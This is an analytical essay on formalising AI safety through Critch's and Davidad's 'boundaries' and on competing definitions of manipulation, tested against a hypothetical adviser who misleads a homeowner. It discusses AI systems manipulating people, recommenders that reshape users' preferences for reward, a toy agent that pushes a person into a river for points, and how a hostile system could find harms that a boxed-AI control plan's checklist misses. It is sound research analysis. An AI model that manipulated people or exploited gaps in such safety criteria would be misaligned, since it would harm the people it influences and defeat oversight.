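Davidad wants to get humanity through the period in which a badly designed AI system could destroy it, and to leave the question of what a good future contains until later. Chris Lakin collected Davidad's statements on boundaries in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (Lakin, 2023). One of them describes a "night watchman", an AI system that guarantees everyone's basic security and does nothing else. Its utility is the lowest score of any citizen, and a citizen's score falls when their boundaries are violated or when they have less than a baseline of natural resources. Davidad thinks such a system could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. By early 2024,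 he had about £50 million from the British government to pursue his wider plan over three years.

The philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, also argues for putting safety before morality, because people can usually reverse an overly strict safety measure but can't reverse extinction. However, he warns that an AI system could faithfully obey a standard theory of duties, including duties not to harm, and still be dangerous. If he is right, Davidad has to choose his features for what they imply about survival rather than for how well they match common moral rules.

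In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Davidad, 2024), Davidad says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. Manipulation disrespects autonomy, and gradual disempowerment looks a lot like exclusion from cooperation, so it matters whether the mathematics of boundaries can express more than the injunction against physical harm.

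### Counting the bits that get in

That mathematics comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022), he represents the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts. For Ana, they would be:

- **V**, her inner states, which Critch calls viscera and which include her beliefs, wishes and organs;
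- **P**, her perceptions, meaning the parts of her boundary that her surroundings mainly control, such as the signals at her eyes and ears;
- **A**, her actions, meaning the parts of her boundary that she mainly controls, such as her speech and the movements of her hands;
- **E**, the environment, which is everything else, including the adviser.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment would affect Ana's inner states only through her perceptions, and her inner states would affect the environment only through her actions. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Real people leak, so Critch measures how much. He uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. The two measures are:

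infiltration = aggregate over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = aggregate over t of I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

The aggregate can be an average over time or a maximum. Infiltration is above zero if the environment helps to predict Ana's next inner state and action even for someone who already knows her present inner state, action and perceptions. Exfiltration, which would include literal mind-reading, is above zero if Ana's inner state helps to predict what happens around her even for someone who already knows her actions, perceptions and surroundings.

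Neither formula includes Ana's preferences. Critch thinks this gives boundaries a special role in bargaining, because two parties with very different preferences can still agree on a count of bits. He also speculates that norms of respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living things have to deal with one another.

### The score for a lie

Suppose a gunman outside Ana's window is equally likely to fire or not, and nothing in her present perceptions or inner state indicates which. Her next inner state will show whether he fired, because she will be either wounded or unhurt. Infiltration at that step is at least one bit, and higher if the wound also shows the bullet's direction and speed.

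Now suppose the adviser is equally likely to tell Ana that a motorway is coming or to say nothing about it. Her beliefs afterwards also reveal which he did. But his words reached her through her ears, and the formula counts only what her beliefs reveal to someone who already knows what her ears registered. They reveal nothing further, so infiltration is zero. The same calculation gives zero for the selective account and the good explanation. The absence of motorway plans and the reasons for staying that the adviser left out are facts about the environment, which can affect Ana's mind only through what she hears.

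This result doesn't depend on the details of the conversation. The adviser could talk to Ana every day for ten years and persuade her to cut off her family, and infiltration would still be zero as long as he used only words. Exfiltration would also be zero if he learned of her loneliness from what she said and did, even if he then exploited it.

Removing P from the condition would make the measure worse, because it would then count whatever Ana learned through her senses. As far as the road is concerned, an honest adviser would score higher than a liar who always announces a motorway, since only the honest adviser's words depend on what the city is planning.

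Even for bullets, infiltration measures information, not damage. If the shot and its path were certain in advance, Ana's wound would provide no new information, and infiltration would be zero. If the chance of a shot were one in a thousand, learning whether the gunman fired would provide only about 0.01 bits on average. The score therefore depends on which possible histories the modeller includes and how likely each one is. Choosing these is like choosing a baseline, though a modeller could base much of the choice on physics and crime statistics.

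### Davidad on ordinary speech

Davidad gave a definition of a violation that applies to single acts in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (Lakin, 2024), after another commenter asked him about seven cases. He starts with a simplified model of a person in which only perceptions and actions cross the boundary. An act is a violation if it makes that model's predictions worse relative to those of the best model that has the same variables but allows other effects to cross.

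| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal route through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Preventing this needs a separate goal, such as providing food |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
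| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone whom an advert has primed | Definitely not | The person making the offer did not corrupt the tendency he exploits |
| Showing them that advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is like that of typical human interaction |

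Davidad's answer about speech agrees with the zero for Ana's three conversations. His answer about the bad trade goes further, implying that a buyer who offered Ana a low price, knowing that someone else had lied to her, wouldn't violate her boundary either. The adviser is most like the advertiser, whose case Davidad calls a "weak point" of the concept.

His partial remedy is to count stimuli as violations when they fall outside the range in which people normally operate. A sound that damages the brain would qualify, and so might some forms of superhuman persuasion. This could be useful because a limit on the length and speed of replies, for instance, would remove the lead over coached debaters that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, without anyone having to rank outcomes. But such a rule would not cover the adviser's lie to Ana, which takes only one sentence.

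The normal range is also a baseline that somebody has to choose. Davidad admits that familiar patterns in advertising are already "pretty bad", yet they are allowed because they are familiar. If the range follows common practice, AI persuasion will become acceptable by becoming common. A designer who instead fixes the range at the practice of some earlier year has to justify choosing that year. Davidad wants additional criteria for psychological harm, and mentions a test for deception and a ban on communication between superhuman AI systems and people.

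### Whether the person's decision rule keeps running

Critch has a test for distinguishing boundary violations from other crossings. He illustrates it with two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, single-celled organisms that can open their membranes to each other and exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary.

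A decision rule, in Critch's sense, takes an organism's present inner state, action and perceptions and gives probabilities for its next inner state and action. Critch proves that if such a rule describes an organism perfectly, infiltration must be zero. He says the rule only has to predict what the organism does, even if it is a bad way of making decisions.

Ana's decision rule keeps operating while the adviser lies to her. She hears a confident adviser, believes him and sells. Any rule that predicts her accurately has to include her tendency to trust advisers, so the lie works through her rule without changing it. Even a conversation that permanently changed how she reasons would count as the rule working normally, because her habits of thought are part of V, which the rule updates.

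To count the lie as interference, the modeller would have to use as the baseline a rule that Ana ought to follow, such as believing only what the evidence supports, instead of the rule she does follow. People broadly agree that it is bad to believe in a motorway that nobody is planning. They agree less about whether Ana's attachment to her house is a reason to stay or a bias that a good adviser should help her overcome, and whether the selective account counts as interference may depend on the answer.

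Critch's test does work without an ideal rule when an influence bypasses the senses. If the adviser put a drug in Ana's tea that made her agree to anything, her next state would depend on the drug in a way that her perceptions didn't reveal. No decision rule that used only her inner state, actions and perceptions could predict her well, so the test would detect the influence without anyone needing to know whether selling was good for her.

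### What counts as permission

An AI system that protected boundaries too strictly would stop a surgeon from operating, because the surgeon's knife crosses the patient's boundary just as an attacker's does. Davidad uses this example to explain why the theory needs boundary protocols, which would let a person consent to a crossing. He attributes the idea to Critch and thinks it would be strictly better than his own approach, but he doesn't yet see how to formalize it mathematically.

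Any such protocol has to specify what counts as consent. Suppose a surgeon falsely tells a patient that she has a tumour, and she agrees to have it removed. His words had an infiltration of zero. If her agreement counts as consent, the surgeon may operate. If it doesn't count because he deceived her, the protocol relies on a definition of deception that the boundary formulas don't contain. Ana's case raises the same problem, since she signed the contract in all three versions.

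Medicine and research ethics have dealt with this by setting conditions on consent. Critch recommends the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution (in this case science) should treat people. The report requires researchers to give their subjects adequate information, make sure they understand it, and obtain their agreement without coercion or undue influence. A boundary protocol with these conditions could forbid the lie and probably the selective account. But protecting Ana's understanding as well as her skin is a choice about which variables to protect, and someone would have to decide which facts an adviser must mention. The protocol would also have to state who may consent for a child or an unconscious patient.

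Purely physical crossings raise similar questions. In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and Davidad, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing asks when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol a host may serve before violating a guest's. He suggests that people will have to choose some boundaries, such as those of property or a town, according to their preferences. He sees this as an advantage because engineers could build systems around boundaries that the law already protects. That would make the definition easier to use, but the values would come from legislators.

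### Counting manipulation as a breach

Lakin takes the most direct approach by counting manipulation as a boundary violation. In his post on formalising safety, he writes that a human mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist informational manipulation, much as a bacterium survives only if its membrane stays intact. An earlier version of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gave mind control as an example of a violated informational boundary.

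This fits badly with the formal definition, which Lakin also adopts. He defines a violation as infiltration, and his example of an influence that is not infiltration is light shining into someone's eyes, which then send signals to the brain. A manipulative video reaches people the same way.

Moving the boundary inwards would classify some hidden influences as infiltration, but not the lie. Lakin already counts a person's interpretation and cognition as part of the boundary, along with the skin. Suppose the modeller put into P only what Ana had consciously noticed. An image that appeared too briefly for her to notice but still changed her mood would then be infiltration. That would be progress, since philosophers often describe manipulation as hidden influence. But Ana consciously hears the lie, thinks it over and believes it, just as she might if it were true. If the same things happen in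 her head in both cases, no boundary inside her head can distinguish them. The lie differs from the truth because of what the city is planning, which is in E.

Cells have a comparable problem. A contributor to the discussion under Lakin's post points out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane. The cell lets them in, as it does nutrients, and the contributor sees no way to distinguish the two without referring to preferences. Distinguishing them by their effects, since the virus destroys the cell and the nutrients keep it alive, requires ranking the outcomes that follow the crossing. For a cell, it is easy to agree on ranking outcomes by survival, but that ranking can't separate the three versions of Ana's case, because she survives in all of them.

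In *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), Lakin turns from defining manipulation to protecting people from it. He suggests reducing their cognitive biases and emotional insecurities, and giving them AI assistants that filter out potentially adversarial information. Making people better at reasoning might help even if nobody could define manipulation exactly. The filter does need a definition, because it has to decide what is adversarial. It also has the same power over Ana that the adviser had, since it could give her a selective account by blocking every message in favour of staying.

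A commenter on the Markov blanket post objects that it doesn't help much to know an attacker can reach someone only through the normal inputs. Closing the other routes is still worthwhile for someone who faces poison or brain implants, but AI systems can already mislead people through their eyes and ears alone.

### Finding Ana in the model

All these calculations assume that the modeller knows which variables belong to Ana. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, questioned this assumption, and Lakin summarised his argument in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* (2023). Suppose a model's variables describe small regions of space at particular moments, and the model contains a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it senses. A boundary around both possible paths includes a lot of empty air, but a boundary around only the regions where the grasshopper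 is certain to be leaves it out when it jumps. People also move in response to what they see and hear, so the same problem would arise for Ana.

Demski no longer endorses the objection in its original form. A modeller can define variables that move with the agent, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin wherever the grasshopper is. This solves the geometric problem, but the model must already be able to identify the grasshopper. Lakin hopes that AI systems could do this by causal discovery, working out from data and experiments which variables affect which others.

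If causal discovery worked, it would find far more boundaries than anyone wants to protect. Bacteria have boundaries, and an antibiotic may kill by breaking them. Tapeworms and companies may have them too. Lakin and Davidad agree that they mainly mean the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of animals and plants, and maybe those of nations and institutions. The formula can't pick these out, so the designer has to specify whom to protect.

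Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on similar formalisms, praised Critch's post highly but doubted the four-way division itself, because he thought both sides or neither might control some parts of a boundary. Critch replied that one could assign each part to whichever side controls it more. That rule would classify attention oddly. Ana directs her gaze, but so does a phone that lights up whenever she looks away. If the phone controlled her gaze more than she did, her gaze would count as a perception, which the environment is supposed to control, and no longer as one of her actions.

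Garrabrant also criticised the assumption that everything changes in step with a single clock, and Davidad agrees that it is inadequate. Better mathematics may solve the problems of motion, attention and time, but it wouldn't change the result for the lie, which holds even for a person who never moves and has a perfectly clear boundary.

### Harm that crosses no boundary

An AI system could kill everyone without touching them, for example by blocking out the sun, as a commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* points out. Davidad's answer, as with the destroyed food supply, is to add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere. Specifying these goals requires little knowledge of human values, because everyone needs to eat and breathe. But the need to add them shows that the list of prohibitions was incomplete, and it is hard to know when it would be complete.

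Some critics doubt that it ever could be. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, one of them imagines that Steve has an enemy, Bob, who knows him well. Bob could create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without Steve ever finding out. Nothing inside Steve's boundary would change. A designer could forbid this particular act, but the critic worries more about AI systems that want to hurt Steve. Such a system could think of methods that no human had thought of, so forbidding every method that humans can think of wouldn't make Steve safe.

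This argument is strong against a finite list that has to restrain a hostile and much more intelligent system. It is weaker against Davidad's plan, in which people keep the most capable systems in a box and accept only plans for limited tasks over limited periods, after checking that each plan meets the safety criteria. The critic allows that boundaries might still be useful if no clever system is trying to hurt anyone. But the checks can detect only what the criteria describe, so a plan that harmed Steve in some way missing from the list would pass, even if no system intended the harm.

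Gradual disempowerment doesn't require hostility either, and it crosses no boundary. If AI systems took over the economy and then stopped maintaining the farms and power stations, this would count as failing to help under Davidad's definition, like withholding the cure. His goals of food and water would cover the resulting shortages, but not the earlier loss of control. The injunction against excluding humans from cooperation might cover that loss. Davidad suggests using boundaries to identify the humans in a model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if an AI system could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. He says he hasn't thought much about this direction. It would also need payoffs for the players, which are a ranking of outcomes.

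The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is only that some suitable set of features exists, so the failures of boundaries don't refute it. Boundaries and a few necessities might come close to being enough, at least for a short period, if existential safety means that humanity survives, but they are not enough if it also means that people keep control of their future. Every citizen has an infiltration score of zero in both of the countries that vote to hand over their institutions, even though one country was misled and the other was well advised. Only a feature that depends on what the advisers said, or why they said it, could distinguish them.

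## Telling manipulation from explanation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a transcript of what an adviser said contains reliable signs of manipulation. Suppose an adviser knows far more than Ana about houses and wants only to inform her. She has one afternoon, so he simplifies, leaving out details that don't matter and some that arguably do. He emphasises whatever helps her follow him and skips whatever would confuse her. A clever manipulator does the same things, and he needn't say anything false.

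Armstrong concludes that explanation differs from manipulation only in leaving the listener with a better understanding. But rewarding an AI system for producing understanding means rewarding it for putting someone's mind into a chosen state, which is close to what people fear from a manipulator. Even a friendly system has an incentive to manipulate people, because its goal is to make them happy rather than miserable, and it can reach that goal by changing their mental states.

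The comparison of techniques holds up, since even an adviser who explains Ana's situation well leaves out facts such as the make of her boiler. The point about reward is weaker than it seems, because a maths teacher also tries to put her pupils' minds into a chosen state, and nobody calls that manipulation. Measuring understanding is the harder problem. A system rewarded when Ana passes a quiz may teach her only how to pass it. Whoever writes the quiz also has to decide which facts bear on her choice. The train times to her daughter's town matter a great deal to Ana, but they wouldn't matter to someone who had no wish to go there, so even a good measure of understanding needs information about what she cares about.

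### Free will in the ordinary concept

People distinguish manipulation from explanation every day without a definition. One could study how they do it and build the same ability into an AI system. Byrnes (2026) tried this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and ended up pessimistic.

On his account, people picture one another as having a self whose desires have no cause. To find out who is responsible for an action, they trace its causes back until they reach such a self. If Bob misleads Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the action through Ahmed to Bob and see Ahmed as Bob's instrument. They would likewise trace the sale of Ana's house back to the adviser if he lied, and to Ana if he explained well.

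But nobody has a self of this kind. Ana's wish to live near her daughter has causes too, and the conversation is one of them. People can usually ignore this because they predict one another poorly. Byrnes expects an advanced AI system to predict people well. The better it predicts them, the less sense it can make of asking whether a choice was really theirs, just as someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't ask whether the rocks are deciding for themselves.

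People also tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Those who learn to steer others, for example by reading *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, seldom think of themselves as manipulators. Byrnes worries about an AI system that aims both to make people feel good and to respect their norms. It might gradually shift those norms until they allowed something monstrous, such as keeping everyone on a heroin drip, while treating each step as helpful advice.

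None of this rules out a precise substitute. Temperature is an exact concept in physics, even though an observer who could track every molecule would not need it. Byrnes therefore considers several candidates, including Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", which counts something as an agent if an observer can predict its ends better than the means it will use. But if someone brainwashed Ana into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and she pursued them with an ingenious plan, she would still be an agent in this sense. The brainwashing would have changed her goal but not her ingenuity. Game theory has a similar gap, since it usually takes the players' goals as given.

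One commenter objected that deception, at least, can be described without mentioning free will. In the commenter's description, A says false or partly true things that predictably give H incorrect beliefs, and H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A. Byrnes replied that this mostly relies on two ideas he had already considered, that A is optimising for what H ends up wanting and that an observer who sympathised with H would think the exchange bad. The commenter seems to be right about lies, because one can check whether the city is planning a motorway without a theory of the self or of Ana's values. The description helps less with a conversation that changes what she wants, because a new wish isn't correct or incorrect in the way that a belief is.

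### How a mind keeps its own parts in order

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gives a reason for optimism in the discussion under Byrnes's post. He suggests that general intelligence works by splitting a problem into smaller ones and passing each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy with one subgoal could often do better by taking over a second copy and making it work on that subgoal too. If this happened constantly, the system could never carry out a complicated plan. So any general intelligence must stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that very different minds would find much the same way to do it. He admits that the argument doesn't show what that way is.

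Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He gives the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The dryer's highest setting would dry it in time but also shrink it. Byrnes thinks the person rejects that idea because they still have the evening at the back of their mind while thinking about drying. Wentworth answered that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they later notice that they missed their real goal and learn from it. The only lesson he draws for AI is that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would offend the supervisor, and learn from its mistakes.

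The puzzle may not require separate parts. Another commenter pointed out that someone who needs to buy food might set himself a reminder but wouldn't consider making himself vomit so that he would be hungrier and buy more. People often plan around their own future states of mind, and something keeps most of those plans within limits.

Even if Wentworth is right, his method might not help Ana. The parts of a mind serve a larger goal, and that goal determines which influences among them are legitimate. A reminder that wool shrinks changes what another part of the mind does, but it is useful information because it serves the plan for the evening. Ana and her adviser aren't parts of a larger system with its own goal. Whether talking about her daughter informed or diverted her depends on her goals, which the conversation changed.

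### Incentive and intent

Another approach is to look at how an influence works rather than where it leads. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) compare definitions along four axes: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it intended to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. Judging incentive, intent and covertness doesn't require ranking outcomes for the person, so these three axes seem useful for a definition that relies little on a model of human values.

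One can test for an incentive with a causal influence diagram, a causal model that also marks the system's decisions and the rewards it is trained to maximise. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, defines an "instrumental control incentive" on such diagrams. A system can have this incentive over a variable X if arrows lead from its decision to X and from X to its reward. Suppose Ana's adviser earns a commission when she sells. Arrows then lead from his words to her beliefs, from her beliefs to the sale, and from the sale to his commission, so he can have an incentive to control what she believes.

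A designer can use the test to spot a risk before anything has gone wrong. A recommender system can't addict a user with a single video, but one that maximises viewing over months might, and the diagram would contain the extra route. However, many harmless systems also fail the test. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, which has an incentive to change what pupils believe and would be useless without one. The test can also miss manipulation. A language model may pick up manipulative behaviour from the novels and web pages it learns to imitate, and an analyst who looked only at its objective could overlook this.

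A system may also have an incentive it never acts on, for instance because it had too little training to discover how. Asking about intent is a way to find the systems that do act on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. More exact tests require knowing the system's model of the world and its goals, which nobody can directly observe in a language model.

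A behavioural test is easier to run. The tester changes how the system's actions affect the world and watches whether it adapts. For example, the tester could tell the adviser that Ana has checked the city's plans and found no motorway. If he switches to a rumour about a landfill site, he was probably steering her towards the sale. If he just accepts the correction, he may have been passing on a mistake.

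A good teacher would also show intent on the same test, because she tries another example when the first one fails. Some researchers accept this and call all intentional influence manipulative, whether or not it does harm. That definition would cover the maths program, and also a recommender system that tries to interest a user in mathematics because she asked it to.

A definition that requires intent can also exclude some manipulators. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needn't know he is manipulating anyone, as long as he wants a certain result and is reckless about how he gets it. Laws on market manipulation differ over intent, which is required in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. But dropping intent altogether would make the definition too broad, because it would then cover a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying out actions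 at random.

### Hidden influence

Many people think manipulation is worse than ordinary salesmanship because it is secret. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and they will find it hard to resist. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think such influence undermines autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the 2019 article, argues that this claim needs empirical testing.

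The simplest test of covertness is to ask users what they think a system is doing to them. Their answers may be unreliable, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system has changed their behaviour, and even the system's designers may not understand how it works. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead measuring how well users understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do, because it is harder to influence someone secretly by a method they understand.

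By that measure, much harmless technology is covert, since few people know how a search engine ranks its results, even when the ranking serves them well. Some hidden influence is also unavoidable. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear about survival, and they may not notice that the wording influenced them. The surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, but he might still manipulate patients through the wording he picks. Similarly, a passenger on a crowded train can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The comparison suggests that covertness matters most when someone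 uses it on purpose, so the test also needs some notion of intent.

Other manipulation isn't hidden. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone makes clear what he wants and how he hopes to get it, and the same is true of many guilt trips and much peer pressure. Carroll and colleagues would call such open influence persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. But "coercion" seems too strong for nagging, which leaves the parents free to say no. The teenager's openness about what he wants also conflicts with some philosophers' view that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods.

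The test also depends on what has to remain hidden. When the adviser lies to Ana, she knows that he is trying to change her mind, but not that he made up the motorway. When he selects his facts, she doesn't know that he has left out the reasons to stay. Even when he explains well, she may not notice that he began with the subject she finds easiest. If even unnoticed emphasis counts as hidden, all three conversations are manipulative. If the adviser has to hide something that Ana would want to know, the good explanation isn't manipulative, but the test then depends on what she would want to know.

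### Harm and bad reasons

Carroll and colleagues include harm because preventing harmful manipulation is the main purpose of defining it. One can test for harm by comparing the person's situation with what it would have been without the influence, as the causal definitions do. Judged by harm alone, an honest adviser would count as a manipulator if Ana followed his excellent advice and an earthquake then destroyed her new home, while a doctor who tricked a patient into taking medicine she needed would not.

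The doctor's case raises the question of whether "manipulation" is a word of condemnation, like "cruel". If it is, nobody can define it without saying what is bad. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, thinks it isn't. He argues that we can define manipulation first and then judge when it is wrong, and that manipulating a spouse to protect her from a serious health risk might be right. This approach suits a designer who wants a value-light definition. But Sunstein also says that his preferred definitions will turn out to contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong.

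The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a definition in 1996 that combines the manipulator's methods with the person's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the standards that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. In *Othello*, Iago does this by creating false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The definition works well for Ana's hardest case, because the selective account may give her no false belief about the roof or the taxes but still makes her attend too much to them and too little to her reasons for staying.

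It matters to a designer whose standards these are. In a 1996 paper, Noggle used the manipulator's own, so the adviser manipulates Ana if he tries to produce a state of mind that he regards as faulty. This version requires few assumptions about values, because the designer needn't know which reasons ought to matter to Ana, only whether the adviser gave her a picture he considered distorted. With an AI system, one could compare what it told her with what it tells a third party who asks which facts matter most to her decision. The comparison would catch many cynical advisers, provided the system answered the third party honestly. It would not catch a sincere adviser who believed that everyone over sixty should live in a flat and mentioned only the facts that supported this. Other philosophers therefore use objective standards, but then somebody has to say which of Ana's reasons are good ones.

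Nagging and emotional blackmail are also a problem for Noggle's definition, because they seem to work by pressure rather than trickery. Surprise parties are the opposite problem, because the friends who plan one try to give someone a false belief, yet few people would call them manipulators. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that trickery and pressure can be understood as forms of one phenomenon. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. This is less of a problem for an engineer, who can write a separate rule for each.

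In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk accepts that trickery explains many standard cases but thinks it fails to explain the most important ones. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works and not because it shows the other person reasons. This seems right for a recommender system that displays whatever keeps people watching. Nobody has to want the viewers to believe anything false, so the system doesn't trick them in Noggle's sense. But it selects what to show them without regard to whether it gives them good reasons for anything. One could test for carelessness by comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

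This account also gets some cases wrong. Someone who dresses up for a job interview wants to make an impression, and one smart outfit shows the employer very little about what he is like at work. The account would count him as a manipulator, though it would be odd to call him one. It would not count a man who nags his brother to give up smoking, if he is sincerely trying to make him see the reasons for quitting. The account is also hard to apply without knowing Ana's reasons, because it requires comparing the adviser's words with those of an adviser who meant to show her those reasons.

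### Cutting the route through a person's mind

A designer who can't say which changes to a person's mind are good could instead train a system that gains no reward by causing any of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a situation a delicate state if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The rest is robust, meaning the designer is content for the system to pursue rewards by changing it.

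Consider a system that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click. In its causal diagram, the choice of an article can lead to reward by several routes:

- article shown → click today;
- article shown → user's loyalty to the site → more visits → clicks later;
- article shown → user's preferences → clicks later.

Building loyalty through good service is acceptable, so loyalty is robust. The preferences are delicate, because a system could earn more clicks by making people's tastes narrower and easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrow from the article to the preferences, along with any arrow that reaches the preferences indirectly through the robust part. They cut it only in the calculation that produces the training signal. In the real world, articles still affect people. The calculation fills in the preferences that the user would have had if the system had taken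 some default action:

ordinary score = expected reward, with preferences as the system's action leaves them

path-specific score = expected reward, with preferences as the default action would have left them

The system can't change the preferences used in the second calculation, so it can't raise its score by changing them. It also doesn't try to keep them constant.

In a small example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An agent with ordinary training pushes them in and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if the person always stayed on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way, and nobody had to decide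 how many points to deduct for pushing someone into a river. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way past them, because the method removes its incentive to use the person without giving it an incentive to help.

They also tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The recommenders were small neural networks, and copies of the best ones regularly replaced the worst. The researchers tried three ways of filling in the preferences: freezing them at their starting values, slightly increasing each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step, and simulating what would have happened under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

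But some drift continued even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulation assumed that exposure creates interest. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence without any motive is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But if the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise him, a system that recommends interesting articles will radicalise him without any incentive to do so. Proving that a state is stable remains an open problem.

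The method removes one value input, at least for the delicate state, because the designer no longer has to rank people's preferences from better to worse. The other definitions of manipulation don't remove this input as cleanly, but the method still needs two others.

Someone has to decide which parts of a person's state are delicate, meaning that a system should not try to change them. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is easy. A teaching program should presumably change what pupils know and perhaps how confident they feel, but not how they will vote. A history course may affect all three. The designer also has to find these parts in the model, where beliefs, preferences and moods may not appear as separate variables.

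The default action is a baseline that determines which future preferences the system serves. If the baseline holds Ana's preferences fixed, the system goes on planning for the person she was on the first day. If it forecasts how her preferences would change without the recommender, the designer has to specify what she would see instead, which might be random articles, the newest articles first, a rival's recommender or no website at all. Carroll and colleagues point out that people might also become more polarised without the recommender, and that treating this change as neutral is a value judgment. Experiments alone can't reveal how preferences would have changed over several time steps, so the designer also needs a trustworthy simulation or further assumptions.

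### An adviser with nothing to gain

Suppose a designer trains Ana's adviser this way, treating her beliefs and wishes as delicate and silence as the default action. We can compare two rewards: a commission of 1 if she sells, and her well-being, using the same made-up values as before.

| What the adviser does | Commission, ordinary score | Commission, path-specific score | Well-being, ordinary score | Well-being, path-specific score |
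|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lies | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Selects true facts | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Explains well | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the path-specific calculation, Ana's mind stays as it would have been if the adviser had said nothing, so she keeps her house whatever the adviser says. This removes any reason for an adviser on commission to lie, but also any reason for an adviser working for her well-being to explain. Both would stay silent if speaking took any effort.

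Byrnes objects to making AI systems indifferent to what people end up wanting, although he likes the idea in some ways and thinks it matches ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. He wants advanced AI mainly to work out true and important things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. He doesn't believe that anyone can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where people are confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. The explainer is therefore optimising people's beliefs, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, this will also affect what people want.

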